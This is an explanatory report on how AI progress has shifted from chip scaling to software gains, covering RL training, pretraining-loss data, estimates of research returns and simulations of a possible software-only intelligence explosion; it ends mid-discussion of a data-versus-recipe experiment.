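# Software-driven AI progress and the plausibility of a software-only intelligence explosion

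## What has shifted from compute to software?

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

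Until about 2023, developers improved large language models (programs that learn to predict and produce text) mainly by training them on more chips. Since about 2024, a growing share of the improvement has come from software: new training methods, practice tasks, better data, and the programs that surround a model. This shift bears directly on whether AI systems could drive their own improvement, because they already write software, but writing code cannot multiply the world's supply of chips.

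### How developers build a model

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The developer runs very large amounts of text and other data through a neural network, which learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the usual measure of performance with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the developer checks the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, while a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11. The average penalty over a body of text is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed much knowledge but does not reliably use it on request.

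Post-training covers all later training, including fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. The part that has grown most is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns by practising. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) describes a common variant in which the model attempts the same question anywhere from a few to hundreds of times and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

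This practice takes place in an RL environment, a task set-up with tools, starting materials and an automatic grader. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, describes how developers make bug-fixing tasks, for example, from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and propose changes to it. The builder of the environment picks a past change that fixed a bug and came with tests. The model gets the code as it stood before the fix, along with a description of the problem, and edits the files. The grader then runs the tests, and the attempt succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and no other test has broken. The builder checks beforehand that the original human fix meets the same standard. Nobody has to read the model's code, so one task can be used for any number of attempts. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used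 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

The last component is the scaffold, or harness, which turns a trained model into an agent. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory and search routines around the model, and sometimes includes several copies of the model working together. A better scaffold can raise performance without changing the weights. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining a predictor on a very large body of data.

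### Three uses of compute

An AI developer uses its chips in three ways. Training compute covers both pretraining and post-training of the final model. Experimental compute goes to testing research ideas, most of which never reach a product. Inference compute runs finished models for customers and the developer's own staff, and would also run any AI systems that worked as researchers.

The compute used for a final training run can fall while the total used to develop a model rises. The research group Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), judged that GPT-5 very likely needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, but probably needed more compute overall because of the experiments involved in developing it. Using press reports of OpenAI's finances, Epoch AI estimated that the company's spending on research compute, including final training runs, grew from about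 $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

RL makes training compute hard to separate from inference compute, because an RL run consists largely of the model producing attempts, which is physically the same work as inference but counts as training. Synthetic data (training material written by another model) causes a similar problem. When a large model writes the data for a small one, the usual accounts include only the small model's training, as Epoch AI points out in a newsletter essay on software progress. A low figure for training compute may therefore leave out much of the compute used to make the model.

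### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose that a developer's old method reaches a score of 60 on some test with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps), and that a new method reaches the same score with 1 × 10²⁵. The new method needs a quarter of the compute, so the efficiency gain is fourfold. The developer can use less compute to get the same score, or it can run the new method on the full 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which should produce a model as good as the old method would have produced with 16 × 10²⁵. This larger number is the effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

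Real efficiency gains can be much larger than fourfold. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic reported that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open base model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP and roughly $0.5 million of computing. Magic compared how well the models predicted text they had not trained on. As with any efficiency figure, the multiple depended on the test: it was about 48 for private code, 45 for research papers and 127 for worked mathematics.

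The concept has two other weaknesses. "Software" here includes data as well as algorithms, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress. The arithmetic also assumes that a fourfold gain at one scale is fourfold at every scale, which is false for scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit grows with training compute. Most estimates put software progress at several-fold a year, with very wide margins of error.

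### The evidence for a shift

From 2018 to 2023 the recipe was scale. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, with more or less the same procedure at each size. GPT-4.5 added a further factor of ten, and OpenAI soon retired it. Had GPT-5 kept to the old pattern of roughly hundredfold steps, it would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

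In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Until then, according to Epoch AI, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new techniques let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

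Kourabi and Patel go further, claiming that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so that for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more RL compute. OpenAI has never confirmed this lineage, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, but data published in late 2026 fit it. On 22 November Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave Anthropic's own losses and showed both companies' losses alongside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capability across many benchmarks. The figures below come from 机器之心's report on Kaplan's charts, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

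| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss barely moved while the AECI score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so their losses cannot be compared with each other, and Radar Digital, in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), adds that the AECI scores come from differing test configurations. Equal losses also don't prove that two models share a base, since separate pretraining runs could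 reach the same loss. Epoch AI also sees some chance that OpenAI trained o3 partly on the output of GPT-4.5. If so, a large pretraining run contributed indirectly to o3.

The industry as a whole shows a milder version of the same pattern. Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over a year "without much training compute growth", and thought better data was the most likely cause. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated during this period, at roughly the time that reasoning models and RL became prominent. OpenAI is the extreme case. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining in the same period, and they estimate that Google's post-training of Gemini 2.5 Pro probably used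 less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining.

### How far it has gone by late 2026

Pretraining progress has since sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because OpenAI's test text is small and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Scores on general capability indices have not sped up as much as the loss. But Anthropic's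 losses also fell faster in 2026, and an unreleased Claude model from November has a loss of 0.225.

A return to pretraining does not necessarily mean a return to growth through chips, though at OpenAI it probably does in part. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes as its null hypothesis that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. SemiAnalysis has also reported that OpenAI is working on a much larger model called "Doug".

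Anthropic's case looks different because most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is under a tenth of what the old trend implied for GPT-5 a year earlier. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. If Kaplan is right, much of the improvement in pretraining is software progress, and the shift towards software goes beyond the shift towards RL that first made it visible.

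The link between the size of a training run and the quality of the resulting model has weakened, but compute is still as sought after as before. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use a lot of it. Developers kept building data centres while their training runs stopped growing, and in September 2025 Epoch AI expected the runs to start growing again. Post-training could be expanded with little extra compute only because it was such a small part of the total, and at the rate it was growing, that would remain true for little more than a year.

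### Two readings of the shift

Some take the shift as a reason to expect a fast takeoff, a rapid climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. RL environments, graders, data filters and scaffolds are all software, so AI systems could write and test them without waiting for a new factory or power station. If a frontier model needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer's existing chips can also train many candidates in succession. Part of this feedback loop already exists on a small scale. Patel and Kourabi note that developers use reasoning models to grade other models' answers where no exact check is available, so a better model makes a better grader for the next round of RL. Epoch AI raises the possibility that better RL environments alone could set off an intelligence explosion, because gains from data may depend less on ever-larger training runs than some algorithmic gains do.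 Each round of improvement would still have to yield enough research to produce the next.

Sceptics can accept all the figures above and draw the opposite conclusion. RL uses a lot of compute on failed attempts, and developers have been paying people with doctorates to write tasks that are hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that it never succeeds. Developers also have to test each new method at a scale large enough to give meaningful results, and these tests compete for the same fixed stock of chips. If Pachocki is right that the other methods mostly draw out what a model learned in pretraining, the gains from any one base model may run out, and the next base model will need its own training run. Salvaggio questions how broad the gains are. RL has helped most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. That does not show that models are improving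 as fast at the parts of research that no program can grade, such as noticing that an approach has failed and starting again.

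## How would a software-only intelligence explosion work?

If a developer's AI systems could do everything its human researchers do, its research workforce could grow even if the developer stopped adding chips. Better software would let the same chips run more copies of a model, or copies that think faster or reason better. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI expands the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI.

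This loop is counteracted by improvements getting harder to find. Each idea can be discovered only once, and researchers tend to find the easy ones early. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of gains that developers have already used up: deleting duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining work, and slows down otherwise.

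Eth and Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, illustrate this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the two researchers need three months to write the six, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write the 18. The work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows down, or "fizzles". If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and the work keeps growing by half each time, that doubling takes a month and a half and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice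 as much work as the last.

### The threshold

A single number, the returns to software research or r, expresses the same condition. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much research the AI systems can do on the fixed stock of chips. S doubles when the developer can run twice as many equally good copies, or when the copies become more capable and their research output rises by the same amount. Let E be all the research effort that has ever gone into the software. Then r is the number of times S doubles when E doubles, and with suitable units

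S = E^r.

To double S, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the doubling before it. If AI systems do all the research, effort per month is proportional to S, so the workforce is also twice as productive as it was during the previous doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra productivity gives the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings:

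2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

The ratio is below 1 when r is above 1, and above 1 when r is below 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.78 times as much work as the last, so a doubled workforce finishes it in about 11% less time. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.69 times as much work, so the doubled workforce needs about 35% more time. The table shows the results in months if the first doubling takes six months.

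| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 321 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 38 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 16 |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold. That takes a little over three years at r = 1.2 and almost 27 years at r = 0.7, even though software progress starts at the same speed in both cases.

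When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, though nobody expects software to reach infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a singularity is harder to reach than such models suggest, because the time for one trip around the feedback loop (the generation time) must rapidly approach zero. If each trip takes at least some fixed time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time. The formula above omits this constraint because it assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately.

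### Why full automation is not enough

Full automation speeds up research when it arrives, and r determines how the speed changes afterwards. With a human workforce of constant size, each doubling of software would take 1.78 times as long as the last even at r = 1.2, because better software would not add researchers. Once research is automated, the workforce grows as the software improves. If r is below 1, that growth is still too slow to keep up with the rising difficulty of further improvements, and the initial burst of progress fades.

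A fading burst can still be large. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling after automation takes one month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this roughly matches the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware combined. The burst would happen on a fixed stock of chips and start from systems that could already replace AI researchers.

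The threshold of 1 also depends on two simplifications. The formula assumes that research requires only thinking. A shortage of compute for experiments would raise the threshold, and according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the threshold could be implausibly high if AI labour is a poor substitute for experiments. The formula also assumes that AI does every task. If some tasks still need people, how quickly AI takes them over can become the binding limit on progress, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows.

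### Estimating r from human research

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, because human effort accumulates too. If the cumulative effort in a field doubles every 18 months, for example, and the efficiency of its software doubles every nine, r is 2. The main source of such estimates is Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*. They use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy:

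(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency, A. On the right, I is the research input at a given moment and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as A rises. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, while at λ = 0.5 it raises the rate by only 41%. The returns to research are r = λ/β. When AI does the research, I is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate therefore rises over time if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1.

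The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test each proposed change on a shared platform, which gives a daily record of research input, and they measure how much stronger each new version plays. Erdil and colleagues converted playing strength into an equivalent saving in computing time and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just below the threshold, but the difference is within the margin of error. Dividing the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in its research input (23%) gives about 2.4, which overstates r about threefold. This simpler method works only if both series have settled into steady exponential growth.

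Eth and Davidson assembled these central estimates:

| Field | Kind of efficiency measured | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computing time for a given playing strength | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | Efficiency of solver programs | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Compute needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of practice needed for a given score | 1.6 |
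| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | Efficiency of solver programs | 3.5 |

They also made a much rougher estimate of r for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7% a year, which would put r at around 4. They advise taking that figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

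All the estimates in the table except the one for chess rest on very little data. For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they used the number of people publishing relevant papers as the research input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* compares this to updating a prior belief on a single data point. The computer vision estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, so it is compatible with both a fizzle and an explosion.

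Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data, and sees weak evidence there against an explosion. Eth and Davidson prefer computer vision because it relies on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, whereas the chess algorithms in the study mostly do not. Vision is not a close match either, because its estimate concerns the computing power needed to train a model, while the threshold of 1 strictly applies to how much research a developer can get from running one.

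A later estimate for language models was even higher than the one for vision, but in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill doubt the inputs they used. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models depend on and which were heavily inspired by work on computer vision. Counting only staff and compute at AI companies misses academic research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill also object to applying Jones's equation to an intelligence explosion. The equation describes economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research many times over within a few years.

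For comparison, Erdil and colleagues put r at about 0.25 for the productivity of the whole US economy, close to other economists' estimate of 0.32. Research therefore appears to yield much more in software than in the average field. This is some reason to take an explosion seriously, but it does little to show whether r for AI is 0.8 or 1.4.

Eth and Davidson start from the vision estimate and adjust it by judgement. Improvements in post-training and scaffolds multiply the gains from better training algorithms and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures do not fully capture, might double it again. This gives a range of roughly 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments and could look for easy gains at each new scale of hardware. They therefore put the chance of a software-only intelligence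 explosion at between 30% and 60% if AI fully automates the research, hardware stays constant and people do not intervene.

### Simulating the explosion

A value of r above 1 does not determine how fast or how large the explosion would be. Davidson and Houlden address that question in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025). Their scenario begins when a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The developer's compute stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal reviews.

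The estimates come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input from a range, calculates the resulting course of events, and repeats this many times. The share of runs with a given outcome is the estimated probability of that outcome. Each run models successive doublings of the level of software. After each doubling, the program calculates how long the next will take and lowers r slightly, until r reaches zero at an assumed ceiling.

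| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden started with a median r of 1.4, taken from computer vision, and adjusted it five times. They doubled it to 2.8, judging that a twofold gain in training efficiency, if the developer spends it on a more capable model, is worth two doublings of the number of copies. They then raised it to about 4 to account for post-training improvements. They cut it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because some past gains depended on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. The three cuts nearly cancel the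 two increases. Most of these factors are guesses, and slightly different ones would leave the median below 1, so the wide range in the table is more informative than the median. About 60% of that range, on the scale they used, lies above the threshold of 1.

### The initial speed-up

Thirty times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast amount to 900 times as much labour, but the median speed-up is only eightfold because experimental compute is fixed and some effort is duplicated. In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up software progress by a factor of about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by a factor of only about 2.8, because researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work. Together, the two changes speed up progress by a factor of about 15.

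Estimates from other methods varied widely. Five AI researchers directly estimated the overall effect at 2 to 20, which corresponds to a software speed-up of about 10. When they estimated separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the figure rose to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median than most of these, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements before full automation arrived.

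### Duplicated effort

Economists call the loss from parallel work the "stepping on toes" effect. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6, so doubling the number of researchers raises effective effort by about 52%. They also attribute only half of software progress to labour and the rest to experiments. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 gives p = 0.3, so doubling the number of parallel researchers would speed up progress by only about 23%.

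This changes the formula for the doubling times. The ratio between successive doublings becomes

2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

The threshold is still r = 1, but progress speeds up more gradually above it and slows down more gradually below it. If the first doubling takes six months and p is 0.3, the second takes about 5.8 months at r = 1.2, instead of 5.3, and about 6.6 months at r = 0.7, instead of 8.1. An explosion with r just above 1 would at first look much like steady growth.

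Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ, and historical data may not provide any. When research input and efficiency both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data, but not either number separately. Erdil and colleagues found that 67 years of American productivity data were worth only about three data points for distinguishing λ from β. AI researchers might also duplicate less work than humans do. Eth and Davidson expect them to coordinate more easily, since a developer can copy a system after it has made a plan, and the copies can share a database.

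On the other hand, the equation predicts that enough researchers working in parallel could make any amount of progress in any amount of time, even five minutes. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, since researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The error would be largest just after automation, when the number of researchers jumps.

### The limits of software

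No program could make a pocket calculator think like a leading scientist, so there must be a limit to what software can achieve on given hardware. Davidson and Houlden estimate in two stages how far current software is from this limit, using the human brain as a reference point.

They assume the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so educating a human expert over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. They also assume that training the first AI systems able to automate AI research will take about 10²⁸ FLOP. AI training could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and they widen this estimate to a range of 100 to a million times.

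In the second stage, they estimate how far human learning is from the best possible learning by multiplying a series of guesses. The largest concerns the amount of data. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, counting one per second. By the rules developers use for language models, that is far too little data for a network of that size, and a better balance between size and data might save a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might contribute a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints another 3 to 100. Multiplied together with several smaller factors, these give a range of 10⁴ to 10¹⁴. They lower the top of the range to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap.

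Together the stages leave room for software to become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate. Davidson and Houlden trust this input least and say it involves "a fair amount of guesswork". They also acknowledge that such gains would far exceed any on record. The largest in Epoch AI's data was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model equal to GPT-2. Eth and Davidson argue more generally that the ceiling is unlikely to be only slightly above human level, because humans were just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science and nothing suggests that evolution stopped near the maximum.

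The ceiling affects progress long before software reaches it, because r falls along the way. In the simulation, r drops by the same amount with each doubling, so if it starts at the median of 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. Progress then slows, although it may remain much faster than before automation. In reality, r may not decline linearly, and if it stayed high until software was close to the ceiling, the acceleration would last much longer.

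### The results

In 57% of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress in one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. Davidson and Houlden round these figures to 60% and 20%. A "year of progress" means a year of combined hardware and software progress at the recent pace. Since they attribute half of that pace to software, three years of progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as before. Two variants of the simulation, one that includes the time needed to train new models and one that introduces automation gradually, led to the same broad conclusion.

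| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years | 18% | 12% |

The one-year figures depend heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden drew that input from a distribution in which a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8, 8 and 16, or 16 and 32. This alone gives a 60% chance of a speed-up of at least 6, enough to fit three years of progress into one, and a 17% chance of at least 20, enough to fit in ten years' worth. The one-year results would have been almost the same if software progress had kept its initial pace in every run, because runs that accelerate roughly offset runs that slow down. The headline result is therefore weak evidence about whether the feedback loop sustains itself, and a sceptic who expects progress to slow down could accept much of it.

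Acceleration makes more difference over four months. In the simulation, 41% of runs fit three years of progress into that time and 12% fit ten years. At a constant pace, about 21% would fit three years and none would fit ten. The most extreme outcomes occur only when r is high and the ceiling is distant. Even then, Davidson and Houlden do not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a new paradigm in AI, because on current trends that would take a 10³⁰-fold gain in efficiency.

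Their simulation represents all software with one number. It treats a better pretraining algorithm, a new set of RL environments and an improved scaffold as the same kind of progress, with the same returns and the same ceiling. If these gains differ in how much compute they need or how soon they run out, a single r estimated from image classifiers could be too high or too low.

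## What is measured software progress made of?

People who argue for an explosion start from the pace at which humans have improved AI software and consider how it would change if AI systems did the work. That depends on where the past gains came from. If researchers kept finding new ideas, a much larger workforce of AI researchers should find them faster. But if most of the gains came from running a few old ideas on ever more chips, extra researchers could not repeat those gains with a fixed stock of chips.

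### Two ways to measure the pace

Both methods need a list of released models, with the training compute, release date and some measure of ability for each. The simpler method picks a level of ability and tracks how much compute models needed to reach it over time. Anson Ho, who reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026, calls this "lines on a graph". The line is often based on only a few models, so one unusual pair can badly distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute savings would be more than 200 million-fold a year. A more plausible estimate comes from comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that took about as much training compute but scores far higher on a broad multiple-choice exam. That implies savings of two- to fivefold a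 year.

The second method fits an equation to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted standard test texts. They began with a scaling law, an equation in which the loss L falls as the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D grow. Then they added the calendar year, Y:

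L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

A, B, α and β are constants, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b measure progress. Each year has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by e^(a/α) and its data by e^(b/β). Training compute is roughly proportional to size times data, so the product of these two factors is the yearly gain in effective compute. In the best fit, effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year, which most people round to 3.

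Later estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. They estimated how much ability rises with compute by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, then attributed the rest of the improvement to software. The result was about sixfold a year, but it depended heavily on the model family used: Llama 2 gave fourfold and Llama 3.1 gave twentyfold. Ho's review also covers a 2025 estimate by Scher of about twentyfold, based on lines drawn on a graph, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of threefold, based on a statistical model. Ho's own best guess is tenfold.

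| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, with updated data) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Statistical model | 6× | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
| Scher | Lines on a graph, plus judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

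The cost of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. This is only a partial check on software progress, because it measures the cost of using a model, and training efficiency may improve at a different rate.

### Why the margins are so wide

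The 2024 equation wrongly treats every developer in a given year as having equally good software. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that if the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the equation attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates progress. But a comparison with controlled experiments suggested that the equation underestimates the effect of extra data, and so credits software with improvements that came from scaling up. On a first pass, Whitfill estimated that progress was overstated by a factor of nine. Applied to the growth rate, that would reduce 2.7-fold a year to about 12% a year. Ho, whose paper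 the objection concerns, calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks several-fold a year is likely, because different methods and individual cases keep giving estimates of that size.

Almost all these figures describe pretraining. The 2024 study excludes post-training by design. The later ones use benchmark scores, which post-training raises, but calculating efficiency also requires knowing how much compute post-training used, and developers rarely publish that. The few rough numbers include the tenfold saving from early reasoning models and an informal, unexplained figure from Anthropic of threefold a year for post-training. The measurements are therefore weakest for the kind of progress that has mattered most since 2024. Ho's tenfold guess covers post-training, but no good data set supports that part of it.

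### Better data

Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But both models are Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and the differences between them look too small to explain a gain that large.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the improvement comes from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on random web pages with little filtering, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that closely match the tasks used to judge models. Developers also buy questions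 and worked answers written by experts, and two of the suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025.

On this view, some of the measured gain comes from a shift in models' abilities toward what benchmarks test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still retains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark tests.

Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence, and proposes holding compute fixed, training old and new recipes on old and new data, and seeing which change matters more. A year later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han ran a similar experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took one public training recipe and one public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest body of text was a collection of web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The makers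 of the newest trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

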